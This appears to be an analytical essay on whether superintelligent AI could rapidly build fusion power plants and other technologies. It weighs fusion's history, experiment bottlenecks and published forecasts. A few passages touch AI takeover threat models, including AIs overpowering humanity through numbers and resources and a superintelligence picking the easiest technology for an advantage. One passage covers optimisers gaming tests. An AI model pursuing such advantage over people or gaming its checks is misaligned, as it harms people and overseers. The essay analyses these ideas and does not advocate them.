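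A formula from economics gives an idea of how much this could matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses it for AI research, where thought and computing power are the two inputs. With thought and physical work as the inputs instead, and the physical work held constant, it becomes

speed-up = (1 − f + f × S^ρ)^(1/ρ).

ρ measures how easily thought can replace physical work. At ρ = −1, the result is exactly Amdahl's law, and substitution gets easier as ρ approaches zero. One estimate of ρ for labour and equipment in American manufacturing is −0.4. At that value, instant thought would cut the 70 years to about 29 if thinking's share was 30 percent, 12 if it was 50 percent, and a little over one if it was 80 percent.

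The last figure is hard to believe, and Forethought warns against trusting such estimates far from the conditions in which economists made them. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed about twofold, not a millionfold. So we cannot use the formula to estimate how long fusion would have taken. It does show that a modest amount of substitution could matter more than a huge increase in thinking speed, and we can check case by case whether substitution was possible.

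### Could physicists have skipped ZETA?

The instabilities that ZETA's designers overlooked follow from equations physicists already had in 1951, so a much better theorist could probably have found them before Harwell built the machine.

The same theorist might have gone straight to the tokamak. Someone who saw the importance of Shafranov's 1952 limit on the current could have saved much of the time before T-3's results in 1968, perhaps up to fifteen years.

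But predicting an instability does not stop it, and how well a tokamak holds its heat depends on turbulence, so it would have been very hard to calculate in advance.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to show how much a good thinker can learn from old data. General relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful physicists could accept the theory before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919. Fusion researchers in 1951 had no data as good as the records of Mercury. The closest they had was Bohm's formula, which was misleading about tokamaks. Better reasoning could have made ZETA unnecessary, but someone would still have had to build a machine like T-3.

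### Could NIF have reached ignition in fewer shots?

The August 2021 shot, which came close to a target gain of 1, was the 177th attempt since 2009, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore's latest attempts at ignition fall short* (2021). Better analysis could almost certainly have reduced that number. For example, a better analyst might have suspected before the first shot that the film supporting the capsule would cause problems, instead of after years of disappointing results.

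Combining tests worked too, since the large improvement of August 2021 came from several changes within six months.

Other delays had little to do with thinking. A capsule can take eight months to make. On the way to ignition the team switched to diamond capsules, widened them, reduced the pits, and finally thickened the shell. If each change had to wait for the results of the one before, and nobody needed any time to think,

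4 × 8 = 32 months

would have gone on making capsules. The team actually took ten years from the end of its first campaign to December 2022. So perfect analysis might have saved about seven years, and more if the designers could have made several changes at once. This is a generous estimate, because the manufacturers also had to learn how to make diamond with fewer pits.

The old data also lacked some information. A large burst of fusion makes it difficult to take X-ray pictures of the hot spot as it grows, so the shots that produced the most fusion left the poorest record of what happened inside them. When the team failed to repeat the August shot, NIF's director therefore planned further shots with a fuel mixture that would hardly burn.

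Researchers can search far more designs in simulation than they can test with a laser. *High-dimensional inverse design of inertial fusion implosions via differentiable simulation* (Crilly, Travis and colleagues, 2026) presents a code that calculates how changing any of 500 numbers describing a laser pulse would affect the result, and can then improve all 500 together. The search found a smooth rise in power that compresses the fuel with little unwanted heating, although nobody had built that shape into the code.

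The researchers first tested the method on a simple shock wave with a known solution, using the code to infer the gas's starting state. The search found a starting state that fitted the solution better than the true one did, because it cancelled out errors in the code. A more powerful optimiser could similarly find a design for a whole implosion that works only in the simulation, and only firing the laser would show whether the design really works.

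### Can irradiation take less time?

IFMIF-DONES, the neutron source under construction in Spain, would need about three years to give a steel sample 50 displacements per atom. Ten such facilities could test ten times as many steels, but each test would still take about three years. Narrowing the beam would cut the time only to roughly two years.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the same limit in AI research. More computers can run more experiments at once, but they cannot shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in order. Running tests in parallel can still save time indirectly. If researchers test one steel and it fails, they need another three years to test the next, but if they test twenty together, they are less likely to need a second round.

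Better thinking helps choose the steels. DeBardeleben (2026, *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*) imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI systems propose 10,000 candidates and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The laboratory picks six to make but has instrument time for only two. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, accepts that choosing and checking would also take less effort with capable AI, but no model can use a measurement that nobody has made. In fusion, each of those two materials would then need years of exposure to the neutron source.

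The most promising shortcut is to replace many of the slow neutron tests with ion-beam tests, which damage steel much faster. This could work if theorists could reliably calculate how the two kinds of damage differ. Steel from fission reactors would help to check the calculation, although most of it contains too little helium. The final check would still need some samples from a neutron source like DONES, so the first trustworthy answer would take years, though later ones might take only days.

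A plant's builders could also start without knowing how long its wall will last. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the builders of GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that accounted for relativity and one that did not, so that they would work either way. Similarly, a fusion reactor could have a wall that operators can easily replace when it wears out. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) plans something like this with ARC, which is due to start before DONES reaches full power. Irradiation tests therefore need not delay the first plant. But if the wall lasts only a few months, the plant will spend much of its time shut down, and nobody will know what its electricity costs until several walls have worn out.

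### Robots and money

Amdahl's law is less discouraging if AI can speed up the physical work as well. Suppose that thinking took half of the 70 years, construction took 40 percent, and unavoidable waiting took 10 percent. Instant thought leaves 35 years. If robots also build three times as fast, the total is

28/3 + 7 ≈ 16 years.

If they build 25 times as fast, it falls to about eight years, nearly all of it waiting. These shares are again only illustrations.

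The figure of 25 comes from *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), which estimates that AI and robots could speed up the physical side of biomedical research by about that much. Biologists work largely with small samples that a robot can handle by the thousand. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where samples and procedures are standard, and less where the work depends on large facilities. Some parts of fusion research suit robots, such as making capsules or testing superconducting tape, but assembling a tokamak from modules that weigh hundreds of tonnes is much less like the work of a biology laboratory.

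People have already shortened some of fusion's physical work without AI. ITER's suppliers, for instance, expanded superconductor production rather than take decades to fill the order. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*, NIF fired 417 shots of all kinds in the 2016 financial year, up from 191 two years earlier, mainly by working more efficiently. An owner with enough money to build ITER alone would also have avoided most of the nine years its partners spent negotiating and redesigning it.

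Robots also take time to build. Trammell considers engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers there are, they cannot do it in ten minutes, because they have to install and test each improvement before they know what to try next. Once the factory has better robots, rebuilding it may go much faster. This suggests that robots would speed up the third or fourth fusion machine more than the first.

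### How often researchers can try again

Other technologies improved much faster than fusion when they were new. Thomas Edison's carbon-thread light bulb of 1879 lasted 14.5 hours, and by 1880 some of his bulbs lasted nearly 1,400. Guglielmo Marconi could send a radio signal about 30 feet in 1894 and 2,100 miles across the Atlantic in 1901, about 370,000 times as far. Tokamaks, by comparison, took more than 25 years to raise the triple product about a thousandfold.

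IFP, which makes these comparisons, thinks fusion looks better if one measures development time from when scientists understood the underlying phenomenon. Marconi and Edison could use decades of earlier research on electricity, whereas fusion researchers had to study hot plasmas while building the machines.

Fusion researchers also had fewer chances to try again. When a bulb burned out, Edison could test another the next day, but a large tokamak takes years to build. T-3's triple product was about 5,000 times too small for ignition. If each generation of machines improved on the last by a factor of ten, closing that gap would take about four generations. If better theory raised that factor to 70, it would take about two.

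| | 15 years per generation | 3 years per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold improvement each time | 60 years | 12 years |
| Seventyfold improvement each time | 30 years | 6 years |

Better thinking reduces the number of machines needed, and faster construction reduces the time each one takes. In this example, better thinking alone halves the total time, faster construction alone cuts it to a fifth, and the two together cut it to a tenth.

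Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power’s future*, draws a similar lesson from electric rocket engines. People used to joke that these engines, like fusion, would always be 30 years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Turchi, a plasma physicist, thinks that frequent, quick tests helped, and that useful fusion experiments may be too large and expensive to test this way. He sees more hope in companies whose designs are much smaller and cheaper.

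Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that engineers adapt when they cannot test often. The builders of space probes think everything through beforehand, rather than fixing problems after release as programmers do, and they fit instruments that can be put to unplanned uses. This is good advice for fusion, but tokamaks are harder to predict than a probe's path, which engineers can calculate very accurately, and have kept surprising the people who run them. In 1986 the team running TFTR, the large tokamak at Princeton, accidentally doubled its confinement time after an unusually thorough cleaning of the vessel. Japan's JT-60 could not enter H-mode, for reasons nobody understood, and its owners had to rebuild it. A superintelligence might have predicted both, but only by solving problems of turbulence and wall chemistry that physicists are still working on.

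### Mathematics has no such wait

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, so a computer could check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work required no physical experiments.

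That problem was unusually famous, but AI has also changed more routine mathematics. DeBardeleben describes a public table that lists the largest known network for each of 126 cases of one problem. By 7 October 2026, mathematicians and their AI systems had set 192 new records that year and changed 80 of the 126 entries. That same month, OpenAI released 372 groups of results from a model it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It is now harder for people to check and absorb the results than to produce them.

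Nearly all of the work in mathematics is thinking and checking, which can go faster. By Amdahl's law, if they take up 90 percent of the time, speeding them up can make the work at most ten times as fast, and if they take up 99 percent, at most a hundred times. In a field where thinking takes half the time, an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast makes the work just under twice as fast.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that AI can do very difficult thinking, but it is little help in estimating how quickly anyone could build a reactor. Its closest counterpart in fusion is the disproof of Grad's conjecture, which AI also helped to settle within months because the work didn't require building a machine.

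### Starting in 1951 and starting in 2026

These calculations cover 70 years of past fusion research. A superintelligence that started that research again from 1951 could have avoided many bad ideas, but it would have had poor tools. Lasers did not exist, physicists had not discovered high-temperature superconductors, and computers could not yet simulate turbulence. The superintelligence might have developed some of these tools early, but each would have needed its own factories and experiments.

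Faster thinking could most clearly have saved the fifteen years or so before the T-3 tokamak. If better theory and planning had saved another fifteen in later decades, thinking alone would have removed about 30 of the 70 years. This is a guess, and it leaves out any effect on the speed of construction.

An AI that started now would have measurements from dozens of tokamaks, simulations that reproduce some of what plasmas do, magnets strong enough for a compact machine, and a laser that has achieved ignition. Less physics is left to discover, so more of the remaining work is building and running machines. CFS's chief executive said in January that SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of 2026 and produce its first plasma in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Clever analysis could shorten the experiments on SPARC, but they can't start until it is built.

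ARC is about six years away on the company's schedule. If thinking took 30 percent of that time, instant thought would save a little under two years. Faster thinking might save more by preventing mistakes. Overruns like those of ITER and NIF would delay ARC by seven to ten years, to between 2040 and 2043. Some of ITER's delay came from faulty parts and optimistic planning, which better designers and inspectors could have reduced. But an AI cannot prevent every delay by planning, because SPARC may behave in a way that forces CFS to redesign ARC.

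Today's AI models are not reliable enough to take over this work. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 250 questions about laser fusion and the physics behind it. The best general-purpose models scored higher than a model trained for the subject, but they still made serious physics errors, particularly in numerical calculations. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are no longer among the most capable, and none had access to the internet or to scientific papers.

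A superintelligence would presumably not make such errors, but how soon it could have a reactor would still depend on more than its intelligence. Epoch AI recommends that forecasters state how many AIs they have in mind, how fast those AIs think and what machines they control. For ARC, control of machines matters most. An AI that could only give advice would have to wait for CFS's builders, while one with its own factories and robots could start building several reactors at once and use the first results to improve the rest.

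## What fusion does and does not imply for superintelligent invention

The boldest forecasts of what a superintelligence could invent assume robots and factories as well as fast thinking. Ajeya Cotra expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after superhuman AIs start work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, she said that AIs that outperform every human expert at computer-based work will probably exist in the early 2030s. They could then use human labour to build robots, and within perhaps another year or two run the factories that make their own chips. She sees a good chance that by 2050 the world will have changed as much as it has since hunter-gatherer times.

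In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the end of this process "supremacy" in AI production, the point at which mines, power stations and chip factories would produce more without people. She thinks people would by then be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result, such as generating energy. In a January 2026 post there, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years, though she calls this an open research problem.

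In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say they think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their model includes diminishing returns, both because the easiest discoveries come first and because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. Total research effort would therefore have to grow about 600-fold over the decade to produce a century's progress. Even in their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AIs match human researchers.

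MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by requiring ten times as much thinking. That only helps where thinking can replace a missing experiment, and more thinking would not shorten a three-year irradiation test. But they also expect less of a speed-up in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics, and note that overall progress is an average across fields. Their forecast could still hold if a decade brought a century's progress in mathematics and computing but no fusion plant.

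In July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, writing in a personal capacity, complained that almost nobody has estimated how hard particular technologies are to develop. Forecasts of economic growth don't provide such estimates. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we could not tell from that alone whether anyone could build nanotechnology.

### The sceptical inference

Fusion suggests a reply to bold forecasts about superintelligent invention. Physics allows fusion, but able people have tried to generate electricity from it for more than seventy years and still have no power plant. So we can know that a technology is possible and still have little idea when anyone will have it.

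This is right, and a line of probability shows why:

P(soon) = P(possible) × P(soon, if possible).

An existence proof raises the probability that a technology is possible to 1, but it doesn't change how soon the technology is likely to arrive if it is possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 50 percent chance of being possible, and a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years if it is. The chance of having it in two years is then 5 percent. Proof that it is possible doubles that to 10 percent, but the forecaster needs evidence about how hard it is to build to go any higher.

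Fusion research has taken decades with human researchers and the budgets and tools they had, so its history does not imply that a superintelligence would also need decades.

### The argument's steps on the fusion record

The argument from existence proofs moves from a natural process to the possibility of a device, then to a design for it, and then to having it soon. Fusion supports the first step only in part, because the evidence that people could build a fusion device came from laboratories and the hydrogen bomb, not from the Sun. Nobody yet knows whether people can build a fusion power plant worth buying.

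Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, sees a similar gap between the human body and robots. In his published debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he notes that aircraft outdo birds in some respects, yet nobody is close to building an artificial bird that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a real one. A natural example proves that its own mechanism works. Algae show that a tiny factory can copy itself if it is made of soft proteins in water and grows out of another cell, but they are weaker evidence for tiny factories made of hard materials. Natural examples also don't set an upper limit on performance, since a fusion reactor's plasma has to produce far more power per cubic metre than the centre of the Sun does.

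Reasoning from physical limits has a similar weakness. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that for Chapter 9, which ends the book's story of human extinction, they guessed at technology close to those limits, including efficient ways to use the hydrogen in stars. Physical limits are a reasonable guide to what a civilisation might eventually have, but not to how or when it would get there.

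The move from a possible device to a design was where fusion struggled for its first two decades. Physicists had the basic equations of a plasma and could not solve them for a turbulent one. Molecular machinery has the same problem in another form. Quantum mechanics describes the electrons in a molecule almost perfectly, but a full description has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could take. Sodium and chlorine, the two atoms in a unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the description needs

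1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers,

about ten thousand times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and they have to check them against experiments.

But an AI may not need to solve the equations. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has predicted more than 200 million. They say it did in some ways what would have taken experimenters millions of years of work. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had already measured. Designers of a new kind of machine would have no such collection to start from, just as Spitzer had no measurements of hot plasmas in 1951.

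In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues more broadly that skill depends on feedback from the world. He expects that AIs improving themselves inside a data centre would get better at passing tests without getting better at the tasks the tests stand for. He cites a study of a well-known programming test, in which human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. The optimiser that exploited errors in an implosion code is a similar example from fusion. But much of Reed's argument concerns markets, where the information doesn't exist until customers act. Plasma behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's choices, so a good enough theorist might need only a few shots to learn what people learned from hundreds.

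Fusion's history gives the least support to the last step, from having a design to having the device soon, because much of the delay came from building machines and waiting for money. Lee adds that factories depend on knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. Some of the knowledge needed for fusion plants does not exist yet, so AIs would have to acquire it by trial and error, only as fast as the machines allow.

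### Human researchers and thin funding

One objection to the sceptical inference is that a few thousand people with unreliable budgets worked on fusion, whereas Cotra imagines millions of much more capable AI researchers. Such AIs might have saved about 30 of the 70 years through thinking and planning alone, on the rough guess made earlier, and could have saved more if they also controlled robots.

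So the objection works against anyone who treats seventy years as a forecast, but it gives less support to someone who expects the whole job to take two years. Extra researchers could not have run experiments on machines that did not exist, and money achieved less than one might expect while the physics was unknown. A lack of funding could also slow the AIs, which would need steel, electricity and sites as much as the human researchers did. Somebody would have to provide these until the AIs had their own industry.

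### Is fusion unusually hard?

Fusion is probably an unusually hard case. People bring it up in debates about superintelligent invention because it is famously late, and most inventions don't need a temperature of 100 million degrees or a machine that takes decades to build. A technology that AIs could test hundreds of times a day in a small laboratory might improve as quickly as the light bulb did. Nanotechnology could be like that, since the parts are tiny and a failed test would waste very little material.

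On the other hand, the technologies in the bold forecasts are not ordinary inventions. Take a spacecraft with a mass of one tonne, travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light. Its energy of motion is

1.29 × mc² ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules,

about a fifth of all the energy the world uses in a year, before counting any losses in the launch. It would also have to survive collisions with dust at that speed. Nobody has shown that this is easier than a fusion plant. The difficulty depends heavily on the definition, though, because a one-gram probe at the same speed needs only as much energy as a large power station produces in about 32 hours.

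### Working once and working for years

A technology that gives one side a decisive advantage, such as the hydrogen bomb, may only have to work, whereas a power plant also has to run cheaply for decades.

Lee describes the same difference in robotics. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he had reported on delivery robots that already worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but they are still not everywhere. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies, and that better AI would therefore remove much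 of the delay.

This objection helps the bold forecasts more for some technologies than for others. It applies well to a single-use weapon, but not to self-replicating machines, the usual example of decisive nanotechnology, because each machine has to last long enough to make working copies. If every machine makes two copies and 60 percent of them work, each generation is 1.2 times as large as the last, and after 50 generations a single machine has on average about 9,000 descendants. If the share that works is only slightly lower, at 45 percent, each generation is 0.9 times as large as the last, and the population dies out.

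### Choosing the easiest of many technologies

Fusion researchers had to make fusion work. A superintelligence that wanted an advantage could look over many possible technologies and pick whichever was easiest. Suppose it has ten candidates, each with only a 10 percent chance of being ready within two years. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is ready is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

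This objection is serious because we could then infer little from one difficult technology about the easiest of ten. It applies even to energy, since an AI that needed a lot of power soon could collect sunlight instead of building a fusion reactor. Writers at Epoch AI cite work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

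The calculation fails if the candidates depend on the same thing. For example, all ten might need automated factories to succeed. The table keeps each technology's overall chance of success at 10 percent and varies how much of the risk is shared.

| Chance that the factories are ready | Chance of each technology, given the factories | Chance of at least one technology |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10 percent | 65 percent |
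| 50 percent | 20 percent | 45 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 100 percent | 10 percent |

In the last row, ten candidates are no better than one. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs an industrial start-up, thinks this kind of bottleneck is real. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on an interview with him, he says a shortage of physical resources for experiments limits breakthroughs more than a shortage of scientists does. Even an AI that could design a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would first need bulldozers to clear the site for a bulldozer factory. In AI research, he estimates that the use of computing chips for new discoveries is at about 35 percent of the ideal and thinks full automation could raise it to 90 percent. That would be a one-time gain, making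 research about 2.6 times as productive.

Uncertainty about the odds has a similar effect. If a forecaster thinks it equally likely that technologies of this kind all have a 1 percent chance of success or all have a 19 percent chance, the average is still 10 percent. But the chance of at least one success in ten falls to 49 percent, because in the pessimistic case every one of the ten has only a 1 percent chance.

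The easiest way for AI to overpower humanity may require no new invention. The Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could prevail by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. The history of fusion power has no bearing on that argument, and if the argument is right, slow progress on exotic technology would not protect people.

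### Fission, with no natural reactor to copy

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first artificial reactor in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. None of these scientists knew that reactors had occurred in nature. In 1972, thirty years after Fermi's reactor, French scientists noticed that uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained too little of the isotope that fissions most easily. They traced the shortage to natural reactors that had run there about two billion years earlier.

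Fission was achieved quickly partly because nuclei do not repel neutrons, so a reactor can work at room temperature. Each fission of uranium-235 releases two or three neutrons, and the reaction sustains itself if on average at least one of them causes another fission. Fermi's team also had a better test than any available to fusion researchers. They could measure how well neutrons multiplied in piles of uranium and graphite too small to sustain a reaction, and calculate from this how large a working pile had to be.

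Thinking took up only a small part of the time needed to develop the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a weapon. Their figure was far too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. The first test came more than five years later, and much of that time was spent building and running the factories that made the fissile material. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's history at ten times its real speed, with about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. They use this to show how little time leaders would have to react, but for it to hold as a forecast, the factories would also have to be built ten times as fast.

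The table compares fission with other technologies. The starting points are not strictly comparable, because some are theories and others are laboratory results.

| Technology | Natural example known at the start | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fission reactor | None | 4 years, from discovery to first reactor |
| Hydrogen bomb | Stars | 18 years, from first laboratory fusion of deuterium |
| Relaying signals by satellite | None | About 19 years, from Arthur C. Clarke's proposal |
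| Spaceflight by rocket | None | 41 years, from Tsiolkovsky's calculation |
| Powered aeroplane | Birds | 104 years, from George Cayley's fixed-wing design of 1799 |
| Fusion power plant | Stars | More than 70 years so far |

A natural example is neither necessary nor sufficient for developing a technology quickly. Fission had none and took four years, while flight and fusion power had obvious ones and took, or are taking, far longer. The technologies that developed quickly relied on physics that engineers could calculate or test on a small scale, and fission also had a wartime budget.

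### How much one case can show

The writers discussed here make claims about what is likely, and a single case such as fusion is weak evidence about those claims, especially if someone chose it because it was slow. Fusion would refute the universal claim that capable engineers can soon copy whatever nature does, but none of these writers makes that claim.

Fusion's slow progress is weak evidence about how quickly technologies that nature demonstrates usually arrive, because people cite fusion for being slow, just as they cite fission for being quick. Suppose one person thinks that 90 percent of such technologies arrive within twenty years of a serious effort, and another thinks that only half do. A technology picked at random would be five times as likely to be slow on the second view (50 percent against 10), so a slow one would be fairly strong evidence for that view. But if we went looking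 for a slow technology, we would find one on either view, so finding it would not help us decide between them. Epoch AI acknowledges the same problem with its own examples of successful forecasts, rockets and satellites, and says the picture might look much worse if we could see all the failures.

This may be why historical cases settle so little. Estimates of how much AI will speed up economic growth range from a few tenths of a percentage point to more than 1,000 percent a year. Cotra, who leans towards the fast end, told 80,000 Hours that each camp can explain the other's mistake. Sceptics think people have always expected the next technology to change everything and have always overlooked the obstacles. Those who expect rapid change think sceptics always assume there must be bottlenecks, and that the ones sceptics name would slow explosive growth, but not to today's rate. Sceptics see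 fusion as another overhyped technology, while those who expect rapid change see it as one of many bottlenecks that AIs could get around.

The causes of fusion's delay are more useful to a forecaster than its seventy-year length. They show that delays are long when each test needs a new large machine, when materials have to age in real time, and when small experiments do not predict large ones. A forecaster can check whether another technology has these features, and the answer differs for vaccines, chips and drones.

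Fusion also doesn't count against the general direction of these forecasts. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes the belief that AI will soon automate its own development, far surpass people and then quickly transform the world. He points out that each part of this belief combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. One can accept that a superintelligence would eventually build fusion plants, and much else, while doubting that it would do so within two years.

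### Comparisons between fusion and general AI

Some writers use fusion to argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, will arrive. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that fusion should come sooner because scientists fully understand its physical laws, agree on a blueprint that will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. By the post's account, nobody agrees on the rules underlying AGI, existing blueprints are thought inadequate at any size, and the largest projects cost tens of millions.

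World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) argues that a promise to build AGI by a certain date is nearly meaningless because computer scientists cannot agree on what AGI means. With fusion, by contrast, we know that it happens and why it is hard to reproduce.

Engineers still can't fully explain how large neural networks do what they do, yet over the last few years the networks have improved much faster than tokamaks. This counts against both arguments, which assume that people build what they understand best first. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the best models went from barely better than guessing to outscoring experts with doctorates on a test of graduate-level science questions in about eighteen months. Since then, AI has helped to settle Grad's conjecture. Developers didn't need a definition of AGI to make this progress, because they could measure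 it one task at a time. The comparison of budgets is also out of date, and World of Weird Things itself describes trillions of dollars of investment in AI.

The human brain is a natural example for AGI, as the Sun is for fusion, and it has the same limitation. It proves that brains can think, but does not by itself prove that a program on a chip can. People closed much of that gap by building and testing systems, which they could do far more often than fusion researchers could build a tokamak. Fusion is therefore a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, but a better one to the difficulties a very capable AI would face in building something large.

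### What an estimate would have to specify

Denain and Ho propose that some researchers pick a technology and define it exactly, state their assumptions about the AIs, and estimate how long the AIs would need or what resources they would use. This extends exploratory engineering, in which people use known physics to work out a detailed path to a future technology. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a published design for self-copying probes with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Such studies rarely specify who would do the work or how fast those workers would think.

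One objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho suggest starting with an easier case, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those could build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they would need thirty years, a superintelligence might still be quicker, but the estimate would show which obstacles its extra ability would have to overcome.

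For a fusion plant, an estimate would have to cover at least the following.

| What to specify | An example |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | 200 megawatts to the grid for a year, using tritium the plant made itself |
| The AIs | A billion, each as good as the best human experts and 100 times as fast |
| What they control | Advice only, one company's factories, or robots that can build several plants at once |
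| What they start with | Today's measurements, or SPARC's results as well |
| Work that must happen in order | Build the plant, run it, find the faults, rebuild |
| How often a design fails | Half of the designs fail, on average six months after starting |

With numbers like these, anyone can check the reasoning. Suppose the AIs build one plant at a time and each takes two years. A plant that works needs three years in all, including the year of operation that counts as success. Each failure adds two and a half. If half of the designs fail, the AIs should expect one failure before a success, so the average is

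3 + 2.5 = 5.5 years.

If better thinking cut the failure rate to one in ten, the average would fall to about 3.3 years. If robots also built each plant in one year instead of two, it would fall to about 2.2. These inputs are invented, and a real estimate would need evidence for each. The estimate also depends on how success is defined. If success meant a single pulse that released more fusion energy than the heating put in, it would no longer require a year of operation or breeding tritium.
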